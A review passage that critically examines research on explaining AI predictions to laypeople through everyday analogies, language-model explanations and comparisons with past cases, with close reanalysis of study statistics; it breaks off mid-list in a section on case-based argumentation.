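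In many workplaces the employer decides whether people use a system, so the main danger of a modest metaphor is that employees will ignore the system's advice. Describing the system as an "inexperienced teenager" could make a loan officer more doubtful of every recommendation, right or wrong. The officer could infer from this description, as from an overall accuracy figure, that there will be errors, but not which loan applications will cause them.

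## Writing analogies for individual predictions

An analogy for a single prediction can change with the case, unlike a description of the whole system. But somebody has to write many analogies, often about features most readers have never heard of, and check that each comparison is true.

### From a concept to an analogy

The process starts with a concept-level explanation, which names the human-readable features behind a prediction. Suppose an AI system labels a photograph as a bedroom and lists a bed, a chair and a fireplace as the features it found. A bed is strong evidence of a bedroom, a chair could be in almost any room, and a fireplace is more typical of a living room. *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2022) introduces six sentence templates for expressing such differences through everyday comparisons, two for each of three levels of evidence.

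| Level of evidence | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Definite sign of; typically associated with | Mayonnaise is a definite sign of high-calorie food, as a trunk is of an elephant |
| Inconclusive | Insufficient; irrelevant | Bread is not enough to indicate high-calorie food, just as a chair could be in a living room or a bedroom |
| Negative | Seldom found in; contradicts with | Carrots are seldom found in high-calorie food, as cats are seldom found in water |

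The inconclusive templates exist because AI systems sometimes rely on features that don't prove the prediction is right, such as the grass around a dog. Knowing that a prediction depended on something like the chair would give a reader reason to doubt the prediction.

In the first study, people chose the template themselves. He and colleagues later automated the choice for a system that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign:

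1. The system estimates how strongly a concept, such as a type of streak, is present in the image, and multiplies this by the weight the concept has in its predictions. A positive result counts towards malignant and a negative one towards benign.
2. A result of at least 0.5 in either direction makes the concept strong evidence. From 0.1 up to 0.5 it is moderate evidence, and below that the explanation leaves the concept out.
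3. The strength and direction select a template. For example, strong evidence can become "definitely a sign of", and moderate evidence "typically associated with".
4. The program picks one of the stored analogies for that template at random.

A reader might therefore see streaks compared to a bird's beak only because the program happened to pick the beak from eleven candidates.

The word "definitely" is stronger than the calculation justifies. The threshold of 0.5 applies to how far a concept moved this system's score, not to how many lesions with such streaks turn out to be cancer, yet "definitely a sign of malignant" reads as a fact about cancer. He and colleagues warn that a familiar analogy may make a misleading explanation more persuasive.

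None of the 37 analogies in the stored set used the inconclusive templates, which were the most likely to alert a reader to a prediction with poor grounds.

### A hundred people fill in the blanks

To find out whether non-experts could write such analogies, He and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific. Half worked on photographs of food, which an AI system had to classify as high or low in calories, and half on photographs of rooms. The researchers chose these everyday subjects so that people could judge the strength of the evidence themselves. Each person wrote six analogies, for a total of 600.

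Participants picked a template and typed a word or short phrase into each blank. They could not reuse words from the task, but they could consult a list of thirteen everyday subjects, such as weather, sports and clothes. The researchers added the list after pilot participants ran out of ideas within a few analogies and began to repeat themselves.

Five experts, all with at least a basic knowledge of machine learning, then assessed 294 of the analogies. All five rated the same 29, and each of the other 265 went to a single expert. Checking an analogy took longer than writing one. The experts averaged about 110 seconds per analogy, while the researchers paid participants for nine minutes' work, or 90 seconds per analogy.

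The experts gave 358 ratings of valid analogies, meaning those that drew on a different subject from the thing they explained. In 198 of these ratings (55%), the expert judged the everyday comparison true as written. In another 49, it would have been true with its two halves swapped. He et al. report that 79.7% of the explanations could be factually correct, but this figure matches 247 of the 310 grammatical cases. Those 247 are 69% of all 358 ratings.

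The experts judged nine dimensions of quality, six on a five-point scale and three with yes/no questions. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Dimension | What the experts judged | Result | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement |
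|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural correspondence | Whether the things on the two sides line up | 2.66 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Relational similarity | Whether the relations are alike | 3.01 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Transferability | Whether the analogy would work elsewhere | 3.52 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Helpfulness | Whether it helps the expert understand the explanation | 3.23 | – | 0.14 |
| Familiarity | Whether the expert knows the everyday things | 4.19 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
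| Simplicity | Whether others would find it easy | 4.11 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Misunderstanding | Whether it has more than one meaning | 15% yes | – | 0.35 |
| Syntactic correctness | Whether it is grammatical | 87% yes | – | 0.64 |
| Factual correctness | Whether it is true, if necessary after swapping | 69% yes | – | 0.22 |

The averages and correlations cover only the factually correct analogies. The experts were told to give false ones a 1 for helpfulness, and including those would lower the average helpfulness rating from 3.23 to about 2.5.

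He and colleagues conclude that non-experts can produce high-quality analogies with this method. The analogies were simple and used familiar things, but they scored lowest on structural correspondence and relational similarity, which are essential in structure-mapping theory.

### What the scores mean when experts disagree

An agreement of 0.14 for helpfulness means that the experts disagreed 86% as much as they would have by chance. One analogy they all rated compared the fact that high-calorie food seldom contains lemon to hair being irrelevant for recognising a human. The five experts rated its helpfulness 1, 5, 5, 1 and 2, an average of 2.8.

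The lemon analogy is clearly flawed. If lemon is seldom found in high-calorie food, seeing a lemon is evidence against a high calorie count, whereas something irrelevant is not evidence either way. Three experts gave the analogy the lowest score for relational similarity, but one of them still gave it full marks for helpfulness. Another expert gave it full marks for both, reasoning that calories are common to foods and hair is common to humans, so neither is distinctive. An expert who gave mostly 1s explained that they "didn't really understand what it was trying to tell me".

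An average over hundreds of ratings can still describe these five experts' overall opinion of the analogies. The individual scores are a poor guide to which analogies are better, because most analogies had only one rater and another expert might have scored them very differently. This matters because He and colleagues used the scores to choose analogies for the skin-lesion system. They kept only those that an expert had rated as true, grammatical and above 3 for simplicity, then made the final selection by hand.

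Alpha can be low even when most scores are similar. Nearly all the familiarity scores were high, so chance alone would produce little disagreement, and a few scattered low scores are enough to bring alpha close to zero. The experts probably agreed that most of the analogies used familiar things, but disagreed about which ones didn't. They did disagree about helpfulness, where the scores were spread much more widely, with a standard deviation of 1.42 on a five-point scale.

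The correlations have a different problem, which is that the same expert gave both scores in each pair. If some experts score more generously than others, the scores will correlate even if all the analogies are equally good. This weakens He and colleagues' suggestion that analogies that do well on the other dimensions are more likely to be helpful. In the lemon example, the five experts gave simplicity scores of 3, 5, 5, 2 and 3, and the rank correlation between their simplicity and helpfulness scores is 0.92. None of that correlation can come from differences between analogies, because the experts were all rating the same one. The researchers picked this example for its disagreement, so the effect is probably weaker elsewhere, but it could still account for much of the correlation of 0.47 that they found overall. Having one group rate simplicity and another rate helpfulness would avoid the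 problem.

The analogies about rooms had significantly higher relational similarity than those about food, but the experts did not find them significantly more helpful, which is further evidence against reading the correlations as causes.

The experts also needed little help understanding the concepts being explained. One analogy that received full marks for helpfulness compared a fireplace in a bedroom to a dog in a fish tank, to explain that bedroom fireplaces are rare, which most people already know. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether an analogy helps a layperson understand an unfamiliar concept.

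### Analogies written by language models

He et al. expected software to take over some of the writing, for example by finding true everyday facts in a database. Language models can now write the whole analogy.

Language models complete analogies about as well as people do. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave six models 846 word puzzles that people had already attempted. One was "novice is to inexperience as child is to what?", for which models favoured "immaturity" while people favoured "youth". Other participants then rated how well the answers preserved the relation, on a seven-point scale. Five of the six models scored significantly higher than people, but the largest average difference was 0.18 points.

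The models gained this small lead by giving fewer bad answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse. Avoiding bad answers is still valuable to a designer, because a reader who sees only one analogy may get a bad one. But a one-word answer is much easier to get right than an explanation of several sentences.

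In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested such longer analogies in a Chinese high school. They gave GPT-4o a textbook passage about a scientific concept and asked it to explain the concept by analogy. Following the psychology of analogy closely, they asked for a source that students know from everyday life, with objects that have little in common with those in the concept but very similar relations between them.

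The researchers had GPT-4o write three analogies for each of ten concepts in physics and biology, and found only 16 of the 30 to be correct. They sorted the faults into four types:

- In 27% of the analogies, the everyday objects behaved in ways that break physical laws or common sense.
- In 23%, the analogy did not match the concept and would mislead students about it.
- In 23%, the same object played different roles at different points, as if the sun stood for the nucleus in one sentence and for an electron in the next.
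- In 3%, the text contradicted itself.

Some of these are failures of one-to-one correspondence, which a fluent writer can easily hide. Shao and colleagues added four instructions that warned against the faults, but the model again got 16 out of 30 right. They then had it choose the best of the three analogies for each concept. Six of its ten choices were correct, compared with about five expected from picking at random.

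Models newer than GPT-4o may make fewer mistakes, but some of the difficulty comes from the concepts themselves. All five of the chosen biology analogies were sound, but three of the five chosen for physics were wrong. A physics teacher pointed out that falling dominoes explain a chain reaction well, but that the conversion of mass into energy has no everyday counterpart. An analogy that covers every feature of nuclear fission therefore has to include an invented one. The teacher's solution was to explain one aspect by analogy and leave out the rest.

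Researchers often use a second language model to check the first one's analogies. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) has Claude Sonnet 4.5 score analogies meant to inspire solutions to research problems, and reports that its scores agree with people's preferences. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a model as judge, to grade ten analogies for each sentence. Such a judge is much cheaper than five experts and may be good at catching false statements, but it can't settle how helpful an analogy is when readers disagree. A judge that perfectly predicted the experts' average for the lemon analogy would score it 2.8, about two points away from the ratings of four of the five experts.

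### What students learned from them

Shao and colleagues then tested what readers understood, which the expert ratings could not show. Students answered twenty multiple-choice questions about four concepts they had not yet studied, and rated their confidence in each answer. All had the textbook explanations, and half also had GPT-4o's analogies, printed before the explanations. The researchers analysed 44 complete answer papers, 22 from each group.

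Students with analogies did significantly better on the biology questions (p = .042) but not on the physics questions. Shao and colleagues attribute this partly to the subjects, since biology is more concrete and its textbook explanations were longer. But they had deliberately chosen two good analogies for biology and two bad ones for physics, one that was wrong and one that required students to imagine something that doesn't exist. The result could equally mean that good analogies help and bad ones don't. The biology result is also borderline and comes from a small sample.

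The analogies made students more confident in both subjects, including physics, where their answers were not significantly more accurate. The effect on confidence was strongest for wave-particle duality, which had the imaginative analogy. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy both with and without the analogies, so the analogies didn't create that problem.

Even a correct analogy could mislead students by leaving something out. On one question about the immune system, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower among students given the analogy. Some of them thought plasma cells recognise foreign substances. According to the textbook, other cells do this, and plasma cells release the antibodies that help to destroy them. The analogy covered the antibodies but not how foreign substances are recognised. Two of the four interviewed students who had read analogies said they read the analogy first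 and didn't return to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. With only 22 students per group, the result for a single question may be partly due to chance, but the wrong answers match what the analogy left out.

Readers of an AI explanation could take the same shortcut. If comparing a streak to a beak makes the diagnosis seem obvious, they may not look closely at the lesion or at the other features in the explanation. They would then feel they understood the prediction but be no better at judging it.

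Analogies seemed to work better when teachers screened them first. In a second study, two teachers each taught one class with GPT-4o's analogies and another without them for a week. They kept six of the thirteen analogies and edited three of them. The biology teacher rejected a comparison between catalysis and a high-speed lift because a lift carries people, so students might confuse catalysis with transport, another function of proteins. The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a homework assignment. This is weak evidence because the teachers knew which class had the analogies and each had only one class of each kind.

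There is no time for such screening when an AI system writes a new analogy for every prediction, but analogies for a fixed list of concepts can be screened in advance. The skin-lesion system uses only eight concepts, so a dermatologist could check an analogy for each, including whether it would mislead someone when the concept is absent.

### Fitting the analogy to the reader

He et al. interpret their experts' disagreement as a sign that analogies need to suit the individual reader. One analogy in their collection compared the absence of something to the absence of bargains in Harrods, the expensive London department store. It got the lowest possible score for familiarity, though many Londoners would understand it at once. The researchers recommend personalising analogies but did not test this.

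The teachers in Shao and colleagues' study personalised their analogies by hand. The physics teacher replaced a jigsaw puzzle with the pixels of a display screen, because students knew screens better. Another teacher, who tried a later version of the tool, liked a comparison of out-of-phase waves to students who do their exercises faster or slower than their classmates. The lesson came straight after the exercise session. The changes seem sensible, but Shao and colleagues did not compare the adapted analogies with the originals, so the study can't show whether the changes helped students understand more.

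Researchers could test this directly by asking readers which everyday subjects they know well. Half would get analogies from a subject they had named, and half would get analogies written for someone else. Everyone would then answer the same questions about the concept. These questions are essential because a familiar source may only make people like the analogy more. In the loan experiments, people who knew the source rated the analogy as more useful but did not rely on the system more appropriately.

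Language models make such a test easy to run, though the prompt may need to specify which subject to draw on. In Liu and colleagues' puzzles, the most common answers made up 85% of the models' responses, compared with 64% of people's. Without a specified subject, models may therefore give most readers the same few comparisons. Personalising analogies also means checking more of them. A separate set of 37 for each of the thirteen everyday subjects on He and colleagues' list would total 481 analogies.

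## Do analogies for individual predictions improve reliance?

He and colleagues then tested their analogies on laypeople, who judged whether skin lesions in pictures were malignant or benign with advice from an AI system. Some participants saw an analogy for every feature behind the advice. The researchers had registered predictions that analogies would improve understanding, lead to more appropriate reliance, reduce mental effort and, if shown only on demand, save time. The results supported none of these predictions. The group that did best on some measures of reliance read a plain sentence about what each feature indicates. People who read the same sentence followed by an analogy did not show the same improvement.

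### The task and the five explanations

The researchers analysed the answers of 280 people from Prolific. Each judged 14 lesions, answering before and after seeing the system's advice, and earned 10 pence for every correct decision. The system was correct on 10 of the 14 lesions (71%), well below its 91% accuracy on the roughly 2,000 lesions from which the researchers chose the images.

Of the 280 participants, 166 reported no experience with or knowledge of skin cancer, and participants' first answers were right 51.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. By the rule for stated accuracy, they should have switched to the AI's answer whenever they disagreed with it.

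The system explained its advice with eight concepts that dermatologists use, such as streaks, dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil. Everyone except the control group saw an example picture of each concept before starting. The researchers changed names like "irregular streaks" to "streaks – type 1", so that participants couldn't guess the answer from the names.

The system was a concept bottleneck model, which bases its final prediction only on scores for named concepts. To get a concept's contribution to the prediction, it multiplies the concept's weight *w* by its score *c*:

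*s* = *w* × *c*.

Suppose type 1 streaks have a weight of 0.8 and the system gives them a score of −0.9, meaning they are clearly absent. Their contribution is −0.72, which counts as strong evidence for a benign diagnosis because its magnitude is above the threshold of 0.5. With a score of −0.3, the contribution would be −0.24, which counts only as moderate evidence.

Each of five groups, with 53 to 62 people per group, saw a different version of the explanation. The table shows how each version presented the absence of streaks.

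| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Advice only (control) | None |
| Evidence label | "absence of Streaks - type 1: strong evidence" |
| Plain sentence | "Streaks - type 1 is definitely a sign of malignant", and a note that their absence therefore supports benign |
| Analogy | The plain sentence and note, then "This is like how a beak is a definite sign of a bird" |
| Analogy on demand | The plain sentence and note, with a "Clarify" button that revealed an analogy |

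Explanations covered four to seven concepts per image, so people in the analogy group saw 56 to 98 analogies in total. The program picked them at random from its stock of 37, so it could compare streaks to a beak for one lesion and to something unrelated for the next.

### Effects on reliance

| Group | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy under initial disagreement | Agreement fraction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
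| Advice only | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 63% |
| Evidence label | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 64% |
| Plain sentence | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 65% |
| Analogy | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 62% |
| Analogy on demand | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 63% |

The groups differed significantly in RAIR (p = .012) and in accuracy under initial disagreement (p = .003), but not in RSR (p = .187) or final accuracy (p = .703). The plain-sentence group scored significantly higher on both RAIR and accuracy under initial disagreement than the groups with advice only, the evidence label or the analogy. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, those who read the plain sentence switched 70% of the time. Those who also read an analogy switched 54% of the time, about as often as people who had no explanation.

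He and colleagues attribute the benefit of the plain sentence to a gap in people's knowledge. The label "strong evidence" is of little use to someone who doesn't know whether streaks are a good or a bad sign, and the sentence supplies that fact. This is plausible, but the sentence may also have been more persuasive. RSR was 0.13 lower with the sentence than with the label. Taken at face value, the averages mean that people who read the sentence switched to right advice 70% of the time and to wrong advice 65% of the time, compared with 49% and 52% for people who saw the label. Neither group could tell right advice from wrong, but the people who read the sentence switched more often.

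Final accuracy fits this reading. If a system is right in 10 cases out of 14, people who blindly follow 83% of its advice can expect to get 64% of cases right, and people who blindly follow 76% can expect 61%. Every group's actual accuracy was within about three percentage points of the accuracy expected from blind following. The evidence label group exceeded its expected accuracy by the most, getting 64% of cases right when 61% was expected.

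Another problem with the control group comparison is that the control group probably disagreed with the AI less often to begin with. It and the plain-sentence group agreed with the AI equally often in the end (83%), although the plain-sentence group switched in 67% of initial disagreements and the control group in 55%. The difference in initial disagreement could be luck, or it could be because the control group had not seen the pictures of the eight concepts and so judged the lesions differently. The plain-sentence group may have had more mistakes to correct, which would help explain why its higher RAIR led to hardly any gain in final accuracy. The label and analogy groups are better comparisons, because they saw the same pictures at the start as the plain-sentence group.

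### Learning, effort and opinions

After the last image, participants ticked the concepts they associated with malignant lesions and those they associated with benign ones. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1 using the F1 measure, which rewards correct ticks and penalises incorrect ones. They also asked participants to rate how mentally demanding the task had been, from −7 to 7, and recorded how long they took.

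| Group | Knowledge of the concepts | Mental demand | Time on the 14 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | – | −0.02 | 7.7 minutes |
| Evidence label | 0.55 | 2.05 | 9.1 minutes |
| Plain sentence | 0.58 | 2.62 | 9.6 minutes |
| Analogy | 0.56 | 2.13 | 9.6 minutes |
| Analogy on demand | 0.52 | 2.95 | 11.0 minutes |

The knowledge scores did not differ significantly (p = .616), and all were very low. Tossing a coin for each concept would give a score of about 0.5, and ticking all eight concepts both times would give 0.69, which is higher than the average in any group. The labels can't have made learning easier, since type 1 streaks indicate a malignant lesion but type 1 dots and globules indicate a benign one.

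Even the people who had read in plain words what the concepts indicate could hardly recall it afterwards. This counts somewhat against the idea that the plain sentence worked by improving understanding, but doesn't rule it out. The sentence was on the screen whenever people needed it, so they may have understood each explanation without memorising it.

All four kinds of explanation made the task significantly slower and more demanding than advice alone. He and colleagues count the lack of any further delay from the analogies in their favour. But the analogies added several hundred words, which would take a couple of minutes to read, and people with and without them both averaged 9.6 minutes. Many participants probably skimmed or skipped the analogies. If so, the experiment is better evidence of what happens when designers add analogies to a screen than of what happens when people think an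 analogy through.

Participants found the explanations in general more helpful than the analogies. Of those who saw any explanation, 61.8% found it at least somewhat helpful. Only 24.5% of people who always saw analogies said the same of them, compared with 51.6% of people who could ask for them. Among those who found the analogies unhelpful, the most common complaint (22.9%) was that they couldn't connect the everyday comparison to the diagnosis. Another 18.6% thought the analogies made no sense, and 10% thought they were unnecessary; one participant compared them to being told that "water is wet".

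People who found the analogies more helpful also trusted the system more, with correlations between .29 and .37 on the four trust scales. But helpfulness was not significantly correlated with any measure of reliance, so a designer would learn little about how people would use the advice by asking them which explanations they found helpful.

The paper's text reports no significant difference in trust between the groups, but its results table shows a significant difference in how people rated the developers' intentions (p = .002, against the researchers' threshold of .0125). The difference in general trust in the system narrowly missed that threshold (p = .017). The explanations may have affected people's attitudes more than the text suggests, although these scales don't measure reliance.

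### How firm is the central finding?

The claim that an analogy cancels the benefit of a plain sentence is based mainly on a difference in RAIR between two groups, 0.70 among 55 people and 0.54 among 53. There are several reasons to be cautious about this claim.

The significance threshold was too lenient. The researchers divided the usual .05 by four, to .0125, because they had four hypotheses. But they compared all ten pairs of the five groups on several measures. Dividing .05 by ten gives .005, and also correcting for the four hypotheses would lower the threshold further. The paper lists the pairs that passed .0125 but doesn't give their exact p-values, so readers can't tell whether the difference between the plain sentence and the analogy would pass a stricter threshold.

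The on-demand group's RAIR of 0.58 casts more doubt on it. Anyone in that group who never pressed the button read the same explanations as the plain-sentence group. If the plain sentence reliably produces a RAIR of 0.70, the on-demand group should have come close to that, unless many people pressed the button and the analogies lowered the group's RAIR. The difference between the two groups was not significant, so both results could reflect a true value in between. In that case, the plain sentence would still help, but less than it appears to, and adding an analogy would also do less harm than it appears to.

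Each person also had few chances to show appropriate reliance. Calculating from the paper's share of correct first answers for each image, people were wrong at first on an average of 4.4 of the ten images where the AI was right. RAIR depends on what they did in those cases. More than a fifth of the cases came from one benign lesion that 96% of people first judged malignant. They were unusually confident about it, and only about a third switched after seeing the AI's correct answer. On the other nine images, about 60% of people with a wrong first answer switched.

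The evidence on RSR is much weaker. The AI was wrong about only four images, and the average person's first answer was right on 1.6 of them, so for many participants RSR depended on one or two decisions. The experiment could easily have missed a true difference in RSR of 0.2 between two groups. The absence of a significant difference is therefore no reason to think that the plain sentence raised reliance on right advice without also raising reliance on wrong advice. If the AI had been wrong about eight of sixteen images, as it was with hotel reviews in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people would have had about twice as many chances to show self-reliance.

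The RSR averages may also be too low in every group. A person who first got all four of these images wrong had no correct answer to keep, so their RSR is zero divided by zero. If people's first answers to the four images were independent, this would apply to about one person in eight. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers scored these people. Counting them as zero would make every group look more over-reliant than it was.

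The per-image figures give this suspicion some support. People started with 1.6 correct answers on the four images and ended with 0.87, which suggests that they kept at most 54% of their correct answers. The reported RSR values average only about 0.40. Part of the gap could come from people who first agreed with the AI's wrong answer and then switched away from it, because they also ended with a correct answer. But to explain the whole gap, people would have had to do this about 10% of the time, and they seem to have switched away from advice they agreed with only about 2% of the time when it was right. Their first answers were no better than chance, so they are unlikely to have been this good at telling wrong advice from right. The scoring can be checked because He, Balayn and colleagues (2025) released the data and code in *User Interaction Dataset for JAIR 2024 paper*. A scoring problem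 of this kind would add noise to all five groups without obviously favouring one of them.

The researchers recruited 486 people and excluded 206 (42%) for failing an attention check or having a missing response. Excluding inattentive people is reasonable, but one of the three checks came during the images and another after them, when the groups had already had different experiences. If long explanations tired people and made them miss a check, the people left in those groups would be unusually patient. The final groups are similar in size, which is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if the paper reported how many people started in each.

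Another limitation is that the analogies were selected at random, so a result averaged over all 37 can't show whether some helped and others confused people. They had also passed only a light quality check. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against adding any analogy that fits the template than against using one carefully chosen analogy per concept.

The paper's summary table attributes the better reliance to the "Concept" condition, which is the evidence label. But the results show that the group given the plain sentence had the better reliance, and the group given the label had the lowest RAIR of all.

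### Analogies on demand

He and colleagues suggest that offering analogies on demand may be a good design. This seems sensible, because people who already understand an explanation can skip the analogy. Offering analogies on demand gave a slightly higher RAIR (0.58 against 0.54) and RSR (0.43 against 0.39) than always showing them, but neither difference was significant.

About twice as many people found the analogies helpful when they could choose whether to see them, a difference that chance would not easily explain. But it may have little to do with the analogies themselves, because people tend to mind an unnecessary comparison less if they asked for it. One participant complained that analogies for straightforward concepts can seem condescending. The paper does not report how often people pressed the button to see an analogy, so some of the 62 participants may have rated analogies they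 had barely seen.

The prediction that this design would save time also failed. The on-demand group was the slowest, at 11 minutes, and gave the highest average rating for mental demand. The paper does not report a significant difference in time or mental demand between this group and the other groups with explanations. Deciding four to seven times per image whether to press a button may be tiring.

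RAIR was higher with the plain sentence alone than with analogies on demand (0.70 against 0.58) and RSR was lower (0.35 against 0.43), but again neither difference was significant. These figures give designers no good reason to add the button and only a weak reason to leave it out.

### Later experiments with language-model explanations

No later experiment seems to have given people analogies for individual predictions and measured how much they relied on the advice, though one may exist. Researchers have instead tested ordinary explanations written by language models. These are relevant because a language model would probably write the analogies in any system built today, and because, like the plain sentence, they give laypeople a fluent reason to agree.

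The closest study to the skin-lesion experiment is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 623 members of the public each looked at 12 images and tried to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also read an explanation generated by GPT-4V, an older model that can interpret images. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

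| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations made good advice more useful and bad advice more harmful. They helped overall because the AI was usually right. Based on these figures, they would stop helping overall if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

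Xu and colleagues also had three dermatologists rate the explanations. When the AI was right, participants were more willing to follow its advice with a language-model explanation than with other kinds, especially when the dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. The explanations rarely contained invented features, but they often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation included the fact that one half did not match the other. This is a real warning sign for melanoma, and a layperson could not easily tell that it was misleading here. In a separate experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions and were much less easily misled.

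*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations raised people's average reliance on an AI without meaningfully improving accuracy. People who saw only the prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong, so they already had some ability to tell the two apart, which explanations could weaken. The more persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and less predictable.

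Experience with AI may protect people somewhat from over-reliance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer. When the AI was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched 73.3% of the time if they had read a text explanation. People with experience did so 36.9% of the time, and switched to right advice 51.1% of the time, so they were at least somewhat selective. But people who have used AI may differ from others in many ways, such as education, so the experience itself may not be the cause.

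One experiment found that explanations helped people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who read language-model explanations agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers and correctly answered 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. Overall, they got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answers. They also outperformed the model, which very few groups in this research have done. Judging from the published percentages, each group had only about twenty people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

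The difference between the tasks may explain why explanations helped here but not with skin lesions. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to answer it, so they can check each step of an explanation against the text and notice where the reasoning fails. Someone looking at a lesion can't check whether a streak indicates cancer, and may not be sure the mark is a streak. Comparing the streak to a beak doesn't give them anything more to check.

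People can spot a faulty analogy when they know both sides of it. In *Flawed but Memorable* (2026), computing students read analogies that a language model had written around their interests. One analogy compared a linked list, a chain of data items in which each item points to the next, to a route between islands in the manga series *One Piece*. A participant who knew the story and was learning about linked lists noticed that the route returns to its starting point, whereas an ordinary linked list ends. The study involved interviews rather than decisions, so it can't show whether noticing such a flaw would make someone more careful about following advice. A layperson reading an analogy about a skin lesion would probably know the everyday side but very little about the medical side.

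## Explaining a prediction by comparison with known cases

A case from the same field as the decision gives laypeople more to check than an everyday analogy does. A diagnostic system could show earlier lesions that looked like the current one, with their diagnoses, instead of comparing a streak in the lesion to a beak. A loan system could show that an applicant resembles two earlier applicants who repaid. Researchers call these case-based or example-based explanations, and the cases usually come from the data the system learned from.

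A reader who sees two loan applications side by side can notice that one applicant has twice the other's debt and conclude that the two cases are not very similar. The outcome of the earlier loan is known, so if that applicant repaid, the reader can infer that the new applicant probably will too. This inference is weaker when the two applicants are less alike.

### Similar cases and analogical proportions

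The simplest explanation of this kind shows the nearest neighbour, the past case whose features are closest to those of the new one. Showing several neighbours is more informative, because readers can treat the prediction as uncertain if the neighbours' outcomes were mixed.

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, points out that readers have no scale for judging whether two cases are similar enough. His example is a system that sorts mathematics journals into quality categories. If the system puts a journal in category B and shows the journal's editor a similar one that is also in B, the editor may reply that their own journal is slightly better, perhaps by enough to belong in A.

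His solution is to explain the difference as well as the likeness, using three known cases. In an analogical proportion, written *a* : *b* :: *c* : *d*, case *a* is to case *b* as case *c* is to the new case *d*. For a numerical feature, such as income, this can mean that the two differences are equal:

*a* − *b* = *c* − *d*

A yes/no feature takes the value 1 or 0, so four cases can show 16 patterns of values. Only six of them form a proportion. In 0000, 1111, 0011 and 1100, the two values within each pair are the same, and in 0101 and 1010, both pairs differ in the same direction.

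The table shows an invented loan example.

| Applicant | Income | Loan requested | Owns a home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (*a*) | 40,000 | 10,000 | Yes | Repaid |
| Ben (*b*) | 40,000 | 20,000 | Yes | Defaulted |
| Carla (*c*) | 60,000 | 15,000 | No | Repaid |
| Dan (*d*) | 60,000 | 25,000 | No | AI predicts default |

The AI predicts that Dan will default, even though his nearest neighbour, Carla, repaid. Comparing Anna and Ben can help explain this to a loan officer. Ben asked for 10,000 more than Anna, matched her on everything else in the table, and defaulted. Dan is likewise asking for 10,000 more than Carla and matches her on everything else. If 1 means repaid and 0 means defaulted, the outcomes for Anna, Ben and Carla are 1, 0 and 1, so Dan's must be 0 to complete the proportion.

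Real cases rarely line up this neatly, so Hüllermeier measures how close they come. After rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, he scores it as

*v* = 1 − |(*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)|

if the two differences have the same sign, and as 0 otherwise. The average over all the features is the strength of the analogy. Suppose Dan had asked for 27,500, and a loan of 50,000 counts as 1. The differences in loan size would be −0.2 and −0.25, which gives a score of 0.95 for that feature and an average of 0.98 for all three.

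A loan officer can dispute this explanation on specific grounds, which isn't possible when the explanation is a beak. The extra 10,000 doubled Anna's loan but increases Carla's by only two-thirds, and Dan has a higher income than Ben. Hüllermeier also allows proportions between ratios (*a*/*b* = *c*/*d*), under which the applicant who corresponds to Ben would be asking for 30,000. Deciding whether differences or ratios matter requires knowledge of lending that the formula doesn't provide. Ben may also have defaulted because he fell ill, in which case his default would be a poor basis for predicting Dan's.

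With a thousand past applicants, a program can choose from a thousand possible neighbours but almost a billion ordered sets of three. Hüllermeier counts this as an advantage, because an unusual case may have no close neighbour but still fit an analogical proportion. But a program searching that many combinations could probably find a strong-looking analogy for many wrong predictions too. Hüllermeier leaves open which analogy a system should show, describes his evidence as anecdotal, and did not test the idea on users.

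### Citing and distinguishing precedents

Lawyers also argue from known cases, but an opponent looks for differences between those cases and the current one. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* uses this kind of two-sided argument to explain AI predictions, including predictions about loans.

Its running example is a dispute over trade secrets. In the precedent, the owner of the secret won. Two facts favoured the owner, who had taken security measures and whom the defendant had deceived. Two facts favoured the defendant: the information was obtainable elsewhere, and the owner had disclosed it to outsiders. The new case also involves security measures and disclosure, but the defendant bribed an employee instead of deceiving the owner, and the product can be reverse-engineered. Suppose the AI predicts that the owner will win again. The explanation is then a debate:

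1. The side defending the prediction cites the precedent.
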